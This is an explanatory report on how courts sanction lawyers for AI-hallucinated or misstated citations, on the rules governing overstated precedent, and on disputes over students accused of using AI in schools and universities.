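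In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered default judgment against the defendant in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, because of its lawyer's conduct. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports three instances of filings with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations. The lawyer continued despite court orders and the threat of sanctions, and gave Failla many explanations, "only a few of which were true", according to her ruling as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). LexBlog reports that Failla also awarded the other side its legal fees, partly because the lawyer had multiplied the proceedings. A further order in the case was for nearly $39,000.

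The client in *Flycatcher* lost without a decision on the merits, and its likely remedy is a malpractice suit against the lawyer. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit did not sanction the client because it had no evidence that he had taken part. A judgment against the client may be the only way to stop a lawyer who ignores all other measures, but it can punish an innocent client for the lawyer's conduct.

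Licensing authorities can impose harsher sanctions than judges. The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the lawyer had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city. When a federal judge asked for copies, the lawyer sent 1,395 pages of case law that contained none of the four, and did not admit using AI until questioned. The judge imposed a $7,500 penalty and found that the brief had misrepresented the significance of seven other cases.

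The Ohio discipline case covered five client matters, including a roof repair dispute that ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment against the lawyer. Judgments against the lawyer totaled more than $647,000, and the AI penalty was about 1% of that. A suspension for the AI brief alone would probably have been much shorter. In 2023, Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, 90 days of which had to be served, for filing authorities invented by ChatGPT and falsely blaming an intern.

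Cases in which lawyers admitted their mistakes give a better idea of the penalties for AI errors alone. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) contrasts the winery case with *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, also in Oregon, where a firm that had cited two fake cases promptly admitted it, took corrective steps and avoided sanctions. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a filing did not exist. The lawyers withdrew the filing and paid their opponents' fees. The judge treated honesty as a mitigating factor and fined the drafter $3,000, but the drafter also lost permission to appear in the case. By contrast, in *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer from practising before it for six months and attributed the severity to a "repeated failure of candor".

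### Who answers when several people handled the draft

Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, but a judge must assess each lawyer's knowledge and conduct separately. Courts have divided the blame in very different ways.

| Case | Who handled the draft | Who was penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca (2023) | One lawyer wrote it with ChatGPT; a colleague signed it | Both lawyers and their firm, $5,000 jointly |
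| Wadsworth v. Walmart (2025) | One lawyer drafted it; two others signed it | The drafter, $3,000; each of the others, $1,000 |
| Lacey v. State Farm (2025) | A lawyer at one firm made an outline with AI; another firm used it in the brief | Both firms, $31,100 jointly; no individual |
| Johnson v. Dunn (2025) | One lawyer added citations from ChatGPT; two colleagues' names were on the filings | All three lawyers; not the firm |
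| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (2025–26) | The client may have written it with AI; the lead lawyer filed it; local counsel stayed out | Lead lawyer, $95,998.72; local counsel, $14,205.66; the clients lost their claims |
| Delaware ruling (November 2026) | Three lawyers, including local counsel who received it at the last minute | Two lawyers, with $3,000 sanctions; not local counsel |

In *Lacey*, a lawyer at Ellis George sent an outline with faulty citations to K&L Gates, whose lawyers put its contents into a brief without checking them. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing the dispute, found some of the authorities persuasive until he tried to look them up. He treated the failure as collective and sanctioned the firms instead of the individual lawyers.

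In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco sanctioned three lawyers at Butler Snow but not the firm itself. She disqualified the lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the bar. She spared the firm because it had taken reasonable precautions against the misuse of AI and had responded well to the problem. The ruling gives firms a strong incentive to have an AI policy, but a lawyer who signs a colleague's work and trusts its citations may still face a heavier penalty than the firm.

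Money and good research tools do not remove the risk. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prominent law firms, can easily afford the databases that Schwartz lacked, but it apologised in April 2026 for AI errors in a court filing.

Many federal courts require a lawyer from another state to work with local counsel, who may see a brief only hours before the deadline. In the Delaware matter, a magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had breached the conduct rules. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer said the filing had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The local lawyer in the winery case told reporters that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs, and had to pay 15% of the opponents' legal fees. Clarke penalised him for staying out of the case, since the court's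 rules required him to "meaningfully participate", but added that this does not ordinarily require local counsel to verify the lead lawyer's citations.

Lawyers who blamed their staff have had little success. Law & Crime reports that one Oregon lawyer said he had delegated the research to staff, who used search engines. The Oregon Court of Appeals focused on the seven months in which the lawyer knew about the fake citations and did nothing. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit also criticised a lawyer for relying on staff to supervise AI work.

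Opponents and judges are supposed to catch citation errors that the author misses, but sometimes they fail. Thiele (2026), in *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties*, quotes a Minnesota judge who reprimanded a lawyer for not looking up the cases in an opponent's brief. The judge imposed no sanction, because the lawyer had cited no fake cases, but said that both sides must do a basic check of each other's citations. An opponent who checks may still miss errors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight authorities in one motion that lawyers had misquoted, misdescribed or taken from the wrong jurisdiction, but the other side's response had flagged only one false quotation.

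Invented cases can end up in a ruling if nobody checks them. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial judge's order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as judges in busy American courts often ask the winning side to do. Invented cases reached a judge's order again in *Payne v. State*, another Georgia case, in May 2026. An error in an order does more harm than one in a brief, because an order can decide someone's rights and later readers have good reason to trust it.

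English judges have put more pressure on the people who run law firms. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities cited in a claim against a bank did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on the client's own research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and held that guidance on AI was not enough by itself. It said that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical and effective steps to ensure lawyers follow the guidance, and that judges in future cases would ask whether they had. American managers have a similar duty under Rule 5.1, but discipline offices enforce it, usually long after the hearing, while an English judge can raise the question soon after the events.

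### Whether penalties deter

Manasco and Bush both reasoned that if modest fines worked, lawyers would not still be filing invented cases. That is plausible but not conclusive, because lawyers' use of AI has also grown quickly, and there might have been even more bad filings without the fines. Some people also continue despite a direct warning. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes plaintiffs who, within 12 hours of an order about their fake citations, filed a declaration containing at least four more.

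Oregon's appeals court tried fixed fines in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio* (December 2025), imposing $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for a false quotation or statement of law. Clarke used the same amounts in the winery case but worried that they were too predictable. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and some might decide that the time saved was worth the fine. So he added the opponents' legal fees, which are harder to forecast and usually larger.

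The Oregon Court of Appeals doesn't always impose the full listed penalty. In March 2026 it sanctioned the lawyer who had waited seven months, whose brief contained at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations. The list called for at least $16,500, but the court limited the sanction to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained what happened and introduced new office procedures. In April, in *Williams v. Honl USA* (2026), it ordered lawyers to pay $8,044.25 in legal fees to the opponent, who had paid to respond to the fake authorities.

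A California judge weakened the deterrent in a different way by ordering a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99 for filing several motions with nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. One more cent would have required a notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. The amount is hard to explain except as a way to avoid that notice. The judge may have thought a fine was punishment enough, but many lawyers fear a discipline file more than the loss of a thousand dollars. Without automatic notices, the bar is also less likely to spot a lawyer who repeats the mistake in several courts.

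How well a fine deters lawyers also depends on their chance of getting caught. Suppose a proper check of a brief takes four hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each, so skipping it saves $1,200. If the court would discover an error half the time, the fine must be $2,400 for the expected penalty to equal $1,200. If the court would discover it one time in a hundred, the fine must be $120,000. Lawyers also care about their reputations, and few make this calculation. But opponents can easily find fake cases, so moderate fines can deter lawyers from citing them. The same fines will do little to deter lawyers from exaggerating a holding that nobody is likely to look up.

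Oregon's schedule of sanctions could in principle cover some of those subtler errors. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* defines fabricated authority to include false quotations and statements of law "not reasonably related to the cite". This definition would cover a brief that cited a tax case for a rule about landlords. But the claim that "landlords are liable when they ignore a written complaint" is reasonably related to a decision about one landlord who ignored three complaints, so a lawyer could argue that it falls outside the definition.

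## Rulings on real authorities misquoted, misstated or overstated

American judges disagreed about exaggerated precedent long before lawyers used generative AI. Lawyers describe past decisions in ways that help their clients, and their opponents expect them to. Courts have had to decide when a favourable reading becomes a false one, and what the lawyer must have known at the time.

### What the conduct rules require a lawyer to know

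Four of the Model Rules deal with misleading statements and weak arguments, and they differ in the state of mind they require.

| Rule | What it forbids | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Arguing a point with no basis in law and fact except a frivolous one; a good-faith argument for changing the law is a sufficient basis | Mostly objective: whether the argument has a reasonable basis |
| 3.3(a)(1) | Making a false statement of fact or law to a court, or leaving a material one uncorrected | Knowing |
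| 3.3(a)(2) | Staying silent about directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the opponent has not disclosed | Knowing: the lawyer must be aware of the authority |
| 4.1 | Making a false statement of material fact or law to anyone else, such as an opponent | Knowing |
| 8.4(c) | Dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation | None stated; states differ on whether recklessness is enough |

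"Knowing" means actual knowledge, though a discipline office can infer it from the circumstances. In the landlord example, a lawyer who read the decision and still wrote "landlords are liable when they ignore a written complaint" knew that the court had confined its ruling to the facts, while a lawyer who copied the sentence from an AI draft without opening the decision did not. The candor rule is therefore stricter for the lawyer who read the decision. The lawyer who didn't read it may still breach the duty of competence. Once an opponent or the judge points out the error, that lawyer can no longer claim ignorance, and Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to correct material false statements they have already made.

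The duty to disclose adverse authority has a similar gap. A lawyer who never found the later ruling that refused to extend liability has nothing to disclose, and one who did find it can argue that its facts were different and that it was not "directly adverse".

Even a lawyer who knew everything could still defend "landlords are liable" as an argument for extending the decision.

### Golden Eagle and the earnest exaggerator

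A 1980s dispute over a faulty computer system raised the same problem. Golden Eagle sued the manufacturer, Burroughs, in Minnesota, and the case was later moved to California. Burroughs's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, argued that Golden Eagle had sued too late under California's three-year limit. Normally, the court that receives a transferred case applies the law of the state where the case was first filed. In *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964), the Supreme Court had left open whether this rule applies when the first state's courts would have dismissed the case because another court was more convenient.

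Kirkland first described this fairly carefully, writing that the first state's law "should not necessarily apply" in such a situation. In the next sentence, the firm wrote that Burroughs's case fell "squarely within" the exception "noted by the Court", but the Supreme Court had created no exception. The firm also argued that California law barred one of Golden Eagle's claims, without citing three later California decisions that the trial judge considered contrary.

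The trial judge, William Schwarzer, thought both positions were arguable but found the presentation misleading. He ordered the firm to pay $3,155.50 in legal fees, and indicated that he would not have imposed sanctions if the firm had presented its point about *Van Dusen* as an argument for extending the law.

Schroeder (1986), in *Golden Eagle Distributing Corporation v. Burroughs Corporation*, reversed that order for the Ninth Circuit. Rule 11 does not require lawyers to say whether an argument rests on existing law or on a good-faith case for changing it. Schroeder objected that Schwarzer's reading treated "the earnest advocate exaggerating the state of the current law" like a lawyer who deliberately deceives the court. The parties are often disputing whether an old case covers a new one, and a judge who has just decided that it doesn't is unlikely to accept that the losing lawyer was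 entitled to say it did. Lawyers would then argue timidly to protect their reputations. On the missing California cases, Schroeder reasoned that a lawyer need not do the opponent's research and then decide, as a judge would, which cases count against the client.

The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Golden Eagle Distributing Corporation v. Burroughs Corporation*, and Noonan (1987) dissented with four colleagues. Noonan rejected the idea that Schwarzer had punished the firm for its manner of arguing: "A false statement presented as a true statement is simply a misstatement." The firm had made no argument for extending the law. The omission was not a close call either, since Schroeder had assumed for the appeal that the missing California cases were directly contrary. Noonan also observed that trial judges depend more on honest briefs than appeals courts do, because they have less time and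 staff to uncover misrepresentations.

Noonan has the better argument about the omitted decisions. One came from California's highest court, and a standard index of later cases listed all three. The sentence about *Van Dusen* is harder to judge. Kirkland had quoted the relevant passage, so Schwarzer could see how far the Supreme Court had gone. A judge given only an overstated conclusion and a citation could not tell that from the brief.

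Part of Schroeder's reasoning no longer holds. Sanctions under Rule 11 were mandatory in 1986, and she thought the rule covered a motion as a whole, not each argument in it. Since 1993, sanctions have been discretionary, and judges have been able to assess each legal contention separately. But the drafters of the 1993 version agreed with her that lawyers need not label an argument for changing the law, though they wanted judges to be more tolerant of arguments that lawyers do label. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with Noonan about omitting precedent. Lexplug's *Jorgenson v. County of Volusia* explains that the court held that failing to cite controlling adverse precedent violates Rule 11, because lawyers must not affirmatively mislead a court about the state of the law.

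### A quotation with the qualifier missing

The Federal Circuit's *Precision Specialty Metals, Inc. v. U.S.* (2003) concerned cuts to real quotations. A trade court had ordered the government to file a response "forthwith", and a Justice Department lawyer filed it 12 days later. When the court rejected the response as late, the lawyer asked it to reconsider, arguing that "forthwith" had no uniform definition.

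To support that argument, the lawyer quoted an appeals court decision but stopped just before a sentence about *Dickerman*, a 1900 Supreme Court case that defined "forthwith" as usually meaning within 24 hours in matters of court practice. The lawyer also quoted Justice Clarence Thomas's remark, in a dissent, that the Supreme Court had never defined "forthwith", but left out that Thomas was referring only to the word "as it is used in" one statute on maritime lawsuits and that he had cited *Dickerman*.

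The trade court judge at first suspected a deliberate attempt to mislead. After hearing the lawyer's explanation, the judge declined to find bad faith but still found a breach of the trade court's own Rule 11 and issued a formal reprimand. The Federal Circuit upheld the reprimand.

The cases were real and there was no finding of deliberate deceit, so this ruling comes much closer than the invented-case sanctions to punishing subtle distortion alone. The fault is also easier for a judge to prove than the one in *Golden Eagle*. Lawyers can debate a characterisation such as "squarely within", but anyone who compares the quotation with the original can see that a qualifier is missing. A text search would still have caught only part of the problem. It would probably have failed to match the altered Thomas quotation, but it could have matched the other passage perfectly because the crucial sentence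 came after the passage ended.

The Federal Circuit has been more lenient about mistaken theories. It reversed a candor sanction partly because a lawyer who chooses a mistaken theory does not necessarily breach the duty of candor if they make no affirmative representation based on the facts, according to FindLaw's *1-10 Indus. Assoc., LLC v. US* (2008). A year later, it held an appeal frivolous in a case where the opponent had complained of repeated misrepresentations to the court, according to Filewrapper's *Today's Federal Circuit practice tip* (2009).

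### Fletcher and the nearly accurate quotation

In January 2026, the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian* set aside a trial judge's order that a lawyer and his firm pay about $33,000 for suing without properly investigating a client's claims. A month later, it fined another lawyer at the firm over the reply brief in the same appeal.

Elrod lists five misrepresentations beside the 16 false quotations. Three attributed a legal proposition to a decision in which the judges could not find it. One reported a reversal where the court had affirmed. In the fifth, the lawyer denied that an opponent had served a formal motion, when it had. None of the five is a pure overstatement like the one in *Golden Eagle*. One of the 16 false quotations came from the opponent's own brief.

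Some of the false quotations were close to the law. The lawyer attributed to *Fox v. Vice*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision, a sentence limiting defendants to fees that they "would not have incurred but for the frivolous claim". The sentence does not appear in the decision, though it very nearly states the test the Court adopted. A court can therefore penalise a lawyer for inventing a quotation even when it states the law correctly, while a lawyer who exaggerates a real holding without quotation marks may face no criticism. There is good reason to punish false quotations, because readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact.

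The candor rule covers only knowing misstatements, and the ruling helps to extend discipline to careless ones. Elrod had no reason to doubt that the lawyer first learned of the errors from the court, so the brief itself was probably not a knowing lie. The court still found the conduct "unbecoming a member of the bar", because the lawyer had repeatedly misrepresented the law by failing to check it. The court also punished the lawyer's evasive answers. The lawyer had blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", but the judges checked the summaries on three free legal websites and didn't find the disputed passages. Elrod thought a franker lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction, so the $2,500 fine shouldn't be read as the penalty for misquotation alone.

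### Farris and the ruling about counting

The lawyer in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) admitted everything. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes, and the trial judge raised his offence level for playing a leading role. His lawyer, appointed at public expense, appealed with two briefs drafted by CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal research service Westlaw. The judges first became suspicious when they saw that the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

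The briefs cited only real authorities, but three quotations were false and the lawyer had misstated the holdings of two cases. According to the main brief, for example, the Sixth Circuit had reversed a leadership increase in *Washington*, but the court had upheld one.

The error about *Anthony* was subtler. The lawyer wrote that the Sixth Circuit had vacated a leadership increase because "[t]here was no evidence [the defendant] directed or supervised anyone else". The court did vacate the increase, but on a narrow point about how to count the people involved in the crime. The defendant had conceded being a director and supervisor. A lawyer would have had to read the court's reasons, not just confirm the case, court and outcome, to learn that the ruling was irrelevant to Farris's appeal.

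The passage is a misstated authority because the lawyer gave a false reason for the result. If the lawyer had removed it and cited *Anthony* only for the paragraph's opening sentence, "The Sixth Circuit has reversed role enhancements on similar facts," that would be an overstated conclusion, since the court had vacated an increase, but not on similar facts. The judges emphasized how narrow *Anthony* was, which suggests that they would have objected to this version too. They wrote that lawyers must verify "the citations and propositions they submit to courts", and that citing real authorities "does not absolve" a lawyer who submits false quotations and misleading arguments. California's proposed wording on authorities "taken out of context" would fit the shorter version well.

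*Farris* is the best support among these AI rulings for penalising overstatement, but it doesn't set a test for it. The lawyer had conceded misrepresenting both holdings, so the judges didn't have to decide how far a description may go beyond a narrow ruling.

The court did not fine the lawyer, but it refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline, though he had never been disciplined in a 40-year career. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs. The court also faulted the lawyer for relying on staff to supervise the AI work, citing Rule 5.3. A staff member had uploaded the documents to CoCounsel, and the lawyer said he then spent six hours working on the resulting draft of the main brief, far longer than he would have needed to read *Washington* and *Anthony*.

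### Noland and the duty to read

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, an employment case from September 2025, a California appeals court had been stricter about reading. CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims and lawsuits, reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false, although most of the cases were real. The lawyer had used ChatGPT and other tools to "enhance" the briefs and conceded that he had not read them before filing. *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025) reports that he had also used AI to cross-check his work.

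Several of the cited cases did not discuss the subject the lawyer cited them for. TDCAA (2025), a Texas prosecutors' association, quotes the court as writing that lawyers must read authorities to determine that they "stand for the propositions for which they are cited", so the duty covers those cases too. This gives some support to a broad reading of "personally verified" in California's new statute. A lawyer could still argue that an overstated decision "stands for" the point in a general way, because it supports part of the proposition.

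The court fined the lawyer $10,000, an amount it considered conservative given his admission and remorse, and sent its opinion to the State Bar. It awarded the opponents nothing. SoCal Appellate's *AI sanctions reach CA* (2025) reproduces the court's explanation that they had not alerted it to the false quotations and had apparently learned of them only from its own order. The opponents had a strong interest in discrediting the brief but reported none of its 21 false quotations, and opponents in that position are even less likely to catch an exaggerated paraphrase.

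In December 2025, another California panel ordered a Los Angeles lawyer to pay $7,500 after the opponents complained of false quotations and misstated cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), the judges considered it irrelevant whether AI was involved, because the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents.

### The Chicago Housing Authority's fourteen misdescribed cases

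In January 2025, a Chicago jury awarded $24 million over two children's exposure to lead paint in public housing. The Chicago Housing Authority asked the trial judge, Thomas Cushing, to overturn the verdict. Its law firm, Goldberg Segalla, cited a decision called *Mack v. Anderson* on one of the most disputed questions in the trial. The families' lawyers could not find *Mack*, and a Goldberg Segalla partner later admitted that it came from ChatGPT.

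The lead lawyer, who had signed the motion, told Cushing that nobody expected him to check the citations of more than 58 cases. He called *Mack* "just an extra" and insisted the problem was a single case. Cushing doubted that and let the families' lawyers file a motion for sanctions. They identified 14 places in the firm's motion where it had cited cases for propositions those cases did not hold.

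Cushing (2025), in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, describes several decisions that a law firm misstated, and writes that the errors "are not nuanced differences in interpretation of the various opinions." In its motion, the firm claimed that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a reduction in damages in a case where the court had refused to reduce a $12 million award. The firm cited another decision as a ruling against speculative damages, but it was about cross-examining a doctor on payments and referrals from a lawyer.

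Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the lead lawyer $10,000, all of it to the families' lawyers. He thought the most serious misconduct was what the lawyers did after they had time to find and disclose the full extent of the errors. Beecher Local's *Judge* (2025) reports that he did not sanction the partner who had used ChatGPT, whose career had already suffered and whom the firm had dismissed. He also warned that lawyers must not become comfortable with "careless or deliberate misrepresentation of facts or the law", a warning that also covers a lawyer who merely failed to read.

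Goldberg Segalla attributed only two invented cases to AI, so the 14 misdescriptions may have been partly or wholly human work. Cushing did not need to decide whether AI caused them, because he was punishing false submissions and the lawyers' response to them. News reports can omit these subtler errors. ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* mentions the invented case but none of the 14 misdescribed ones.

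### Exaggeration with nothing else wrong

None of the AI rulings above rests on an overstated conclusion alone. The closest is *In re A.S.*, an Illinois appeal from August 2025. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, reports a $1,000 fine for a lawyer who had wilfully cited several cases for propositions they did not support. The lawyer insisted that the citations were accurate. The example is uncertain because the tracker also calls the cases "hallucinated", so some may not have existed, and because a court had sanctioned the same lawyer about two months earlier.

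Other courts have treated misdescribed cases as serious, but in filings that also contained worse errors. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit counted real cases that did not support the stated proposition together with invented ones. In *Golden Eagle*, the Ninth Circuit had protected a lawyer who sincerely exaggerated, but in 2024 it struck a brief and dismissed an appeal. According to *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Case For Citing ‘Fabricated Cases’* (2024), the brief cited nonexistent cases and misrepresented real ones.

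How people discover these errors explains much of the pattern. An invented case or a strange file name makes someone suspicious enough to read the remaining authorities. In Chicago, 14 misdescriptions came to light because one case, *Mack*, could not be found. If the firm had removed *Mack* before filing, the families' lawyers might still have challenged some of the other citations, but they would have had less reason to check the whole motion.

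Even an opponent who notices an exaggeration will usually just correct it in a reply. The landlord's lawyer would write that the decision involved three ignored complaints and that the court limited its holding to those facts. The judge would reject the tenant's reading without asking why the tenant's lawyer had adopted it. That is often a good outcome, because the court gets the law right and nobody has to litigate a sanction. But it depends on the opponent reading the decision, and an opponent without a lawyer may not know where to find it.

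Cushing's remark about "nuanced differences" would also help a lawyer accused only of overstatement. He used it to show how bad the errors were, but it implies that a genuine disagreement about how broad a holding is belongs in a different category.

### Letters, contracts and memos

When a lawyer advises a client, Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions, and Rule 2.1 requires independent professional judgement and candid advice. A lawyer can violate either rule without knowingly saying anything false. If a lawyer sends a tenant an AI-drafted letter that overstates a decision as "landlords are liable when they ignore a written complaint", the tenant can't properly weigh the risk of going to court. If the lawyer never read the decision, the letter contains no independent judgement either. As written, these two rules cover overstated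 advice more easily than the candor rule covers an overstated brief.

The rules are looser for letters to an opponent. Rule 4.1 forbids knowingly false statements of material fact or law, but a comment on the rule says that lawyers generally have no duty to tell the other side about relevant facts. A letter demanding payment from the landlord can usually leave out the later ruling that refused to extend liability, although the comment also says that a partly true but misleading statement can amount to a misrepresentation. In a brief, the lawyer would have to disclose that ruling if the lawyer knew of it, it was controlling and directly adverse, and the opponent had not mentioned it.

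A client who sues for negligence must prove that the lawyer's careless advice caused a loss, but not that the lawyer was dishonest. Causation is often the hardest part to prove when the advice was only exaggerated.

Suppose the tenant's claim would be worth $100,000 if it succeeded, and the landlord offers $30,000 to settle. The lawyer's letter makes victory sound almost certain, so the tenant refuses the offer, spends $15,000 on a trial and loses. Accurate advice would have put the chance of winning at 40%, which made the trial worth $25,000 on average after costs. That is less than the offer, so the tenant can plausibly claim that accurate advice would have led to a settlement. At 50%, the trial would have been worth $35,000, and a sensible client might have refused the offer anyway. The negligence claim could therefore depend on whether the chance of winning was 40% or 50%, and nobody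 can measure it that precisely.

Contracts raise the same difficulty. An AI summary of a lease might state that a tenant "may end the lease after a year" but omit "if the landlord agrees". A shop owner who relies on it may owe two more years' rent. To recover that money from the lawyer, the owner would have to show that the landlord would have dropped the condition, or that the owner would have rented somewhere else. If the owner would have signed anyway, the lawyer was careless but the omission caused no loss. The owner may also not discover the mistake until they try to leave.

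American courts generally do not hold lawyers liable in negligence for a reasonable judgement on an unsettled point of law, but they expect the lawyer to have researched it. A lawyer who read the landlord decision and took an optimistic view of it has a fair defence, and a much stronger one than a lawyer who pasted the same view from an AI memo without reading anything. The candor rule, oddly, is harder on the lawyer who read the decision.

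### How strictly should courts police overstatement?

Judges rely on lawyers to describe precedent honestly, and a misdescription harms other people. In *Noland*, the justices spent what they called excessive time checking authorities, and in *Farris* a prisoner's appeal was delayed. Generative AI also makes exaggeration easier, because a lawyer who asks for a stronger paragraph can get one in seconds without deciding which qualification to drop. Noonan's point about overworked trial judges matters more now than it did in 1987.

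Schroeder's objections also still have force. Lawyers have often changed the law by insisting that an old ruling covered a new situation, and a lawyer who feared a sanction might never have tried. Courts would also punish overstatement inconsistently. Schroeder cited a Federal Judicial Center study in which judges disagreed considerably about what violated Rule 11, and the readers in Belem and colleagues' experiment agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain. Opponents could use sanctions motions as a weapon. Schroeder estimated that the litigation over Kirkland's $3,155.50 had already cost many times that amount.

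Courts would do better to ask whether the lawyer had read the decision before describing it. Judges would then not have to grade the strength of every sentence. The Sixth Circuit came close to this approach in *Farris* when it ordered the lawyer to produce each authority and explain any discrepancy with the briefs. Kirkland could have answered such an order by pointing to the passage in *Van Dusen*, but Farris's lawyer could point to nothing in *Anthony* that supported him. A lawyer who read a decision and overstated it in good faith would pass this test, while one who read it and deliberately misdescribed it would still face the candor rule. However, a lawyer can read the decision for the first time after the judge asks about it, and time records may be the only evidence of when the lawyer read it.

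## Disputes over AI in schools and universities

Most reported disputes over AI in education begin when a school or university accuses a student of using it. The main question is who wrote the work. Its accuracy matters mostly as evidence of authorship, since a student who had looked up the sources would be unlikely to cite books that do not exist. Some accusations have themselves contained the same errors as lawyers' briefs, including an estimate stated as fact and a source cited for something it does not say.

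### Fifty-two minutes in Hingham

In December 2023, two students at Hingham High School in Massachusetts submitted a script for a history documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Turnitin, which checks student work for copying and AI text, flagged parts of it. Their teacher then used a browser tool that tracks edits and found large blocks of pasted text. One of the students, whom the court calls RNH, had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The footnotes cited books that do not exist, including one by "Jane Doe". When the head of social studies met RNH, he admitted pasting in text from Grammarly, a writing tool that includes generative AI.

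The school gave RNH zeros for his notes and draft script, ordered a Saturday detention and let him start again alone on a new topic. He finished the year with a C-plus in history. His parents sued to raise the grade to a B and remove the detention from his record. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), Magistrate Judge Levenson of the federal court in Massachusetts refused to order either change while the case continued.

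Levenson tested the process against *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which the Supreme Court required public schools to tell students what they are accused of and hear their side before suspending them for up to ten days. Hingham had done both before imposing a much lighter penalty. To overturn the punishment itself, the parents would have had to show official conduct that "shocks the conscience". Levenson quoted an earlier ruling that due process "does not guarantee satisfactory, or even correct, outcomes". The parents also objected that the school handbook never mentioned AI, but it did ban "unauthorized use of technology", and RNH had no authorisation to paste in generated text.

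The parents' lawyer questioned the accuracy of AI detectors. Levenson did not have to decide that point because both sides agreed that RNH had used AI. The ruling therefore gives little support to a school that has only a detector score. The ruling was also preliminary, and the family's lawyer told the Hingham Anchor that the case would continue.

### A score of 100% at Adelphi

A history professor at Adelphi University in New York reported an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student, after Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. The violation report did not explain how Turnitin arrived at the score, according to LongIsland.com's *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. Newby denied the accusation and said his only help came from a tutor in the university's programme for autistic students. Adelphi found that he had broken its academic integrity code,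 sent him to a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. His parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second offence could mean expulsion.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Justice Randy Sue Marber, a New York trial judge, ruled for Newby on 28 January and ordered the university to expunge his record. According to Newsday, she called Adelphi's finding and its denial of his appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason". The law firm Steptoe explains in *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* that Adelphi had failed to consider Newby's evidence and so deprived him of a meaningful appeal. Another law firm, LCW, concludes in *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* that someone uninvolved in the original decision should hear an appeal.

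Some press coverage overstated the ruling. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found he did not use AI to cheat. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) said the judge found the allegations "completely false", a phrase Newsday attributes to Newby. Marber's words, as quoted by Newsday, mean only that Adelphi had no proper basis for its finding, which would be true whether Newby or an AI wrote the essay.

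### The Minnesota expulsion

Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an exam in August 2024 that allowed class materials but banned AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that four graders were suspicious of his answers, and that one ran the questions through an AI program and found the results comparable. Yang replied to the charge in 35 pages and chose a formal hearing, which resembled a trial in that an advocate represented him and both sides cross-examined witnesses.

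The panel unanimously found it more likely than not that Yang had used AI, and it expelled him. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony, but did not rely on AI-detection evidence. Yang's adviser, who had taught at the university for 45 years, said there was no strong evidence of cheating, according to Racket's *Did This Student Cheat or Does the U Have a Weird Vendetta* (2025). But Yang had received a warning a year earlier for homework that contained the words "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". He explained that he had used AI only to check his English, according to TechSpot.

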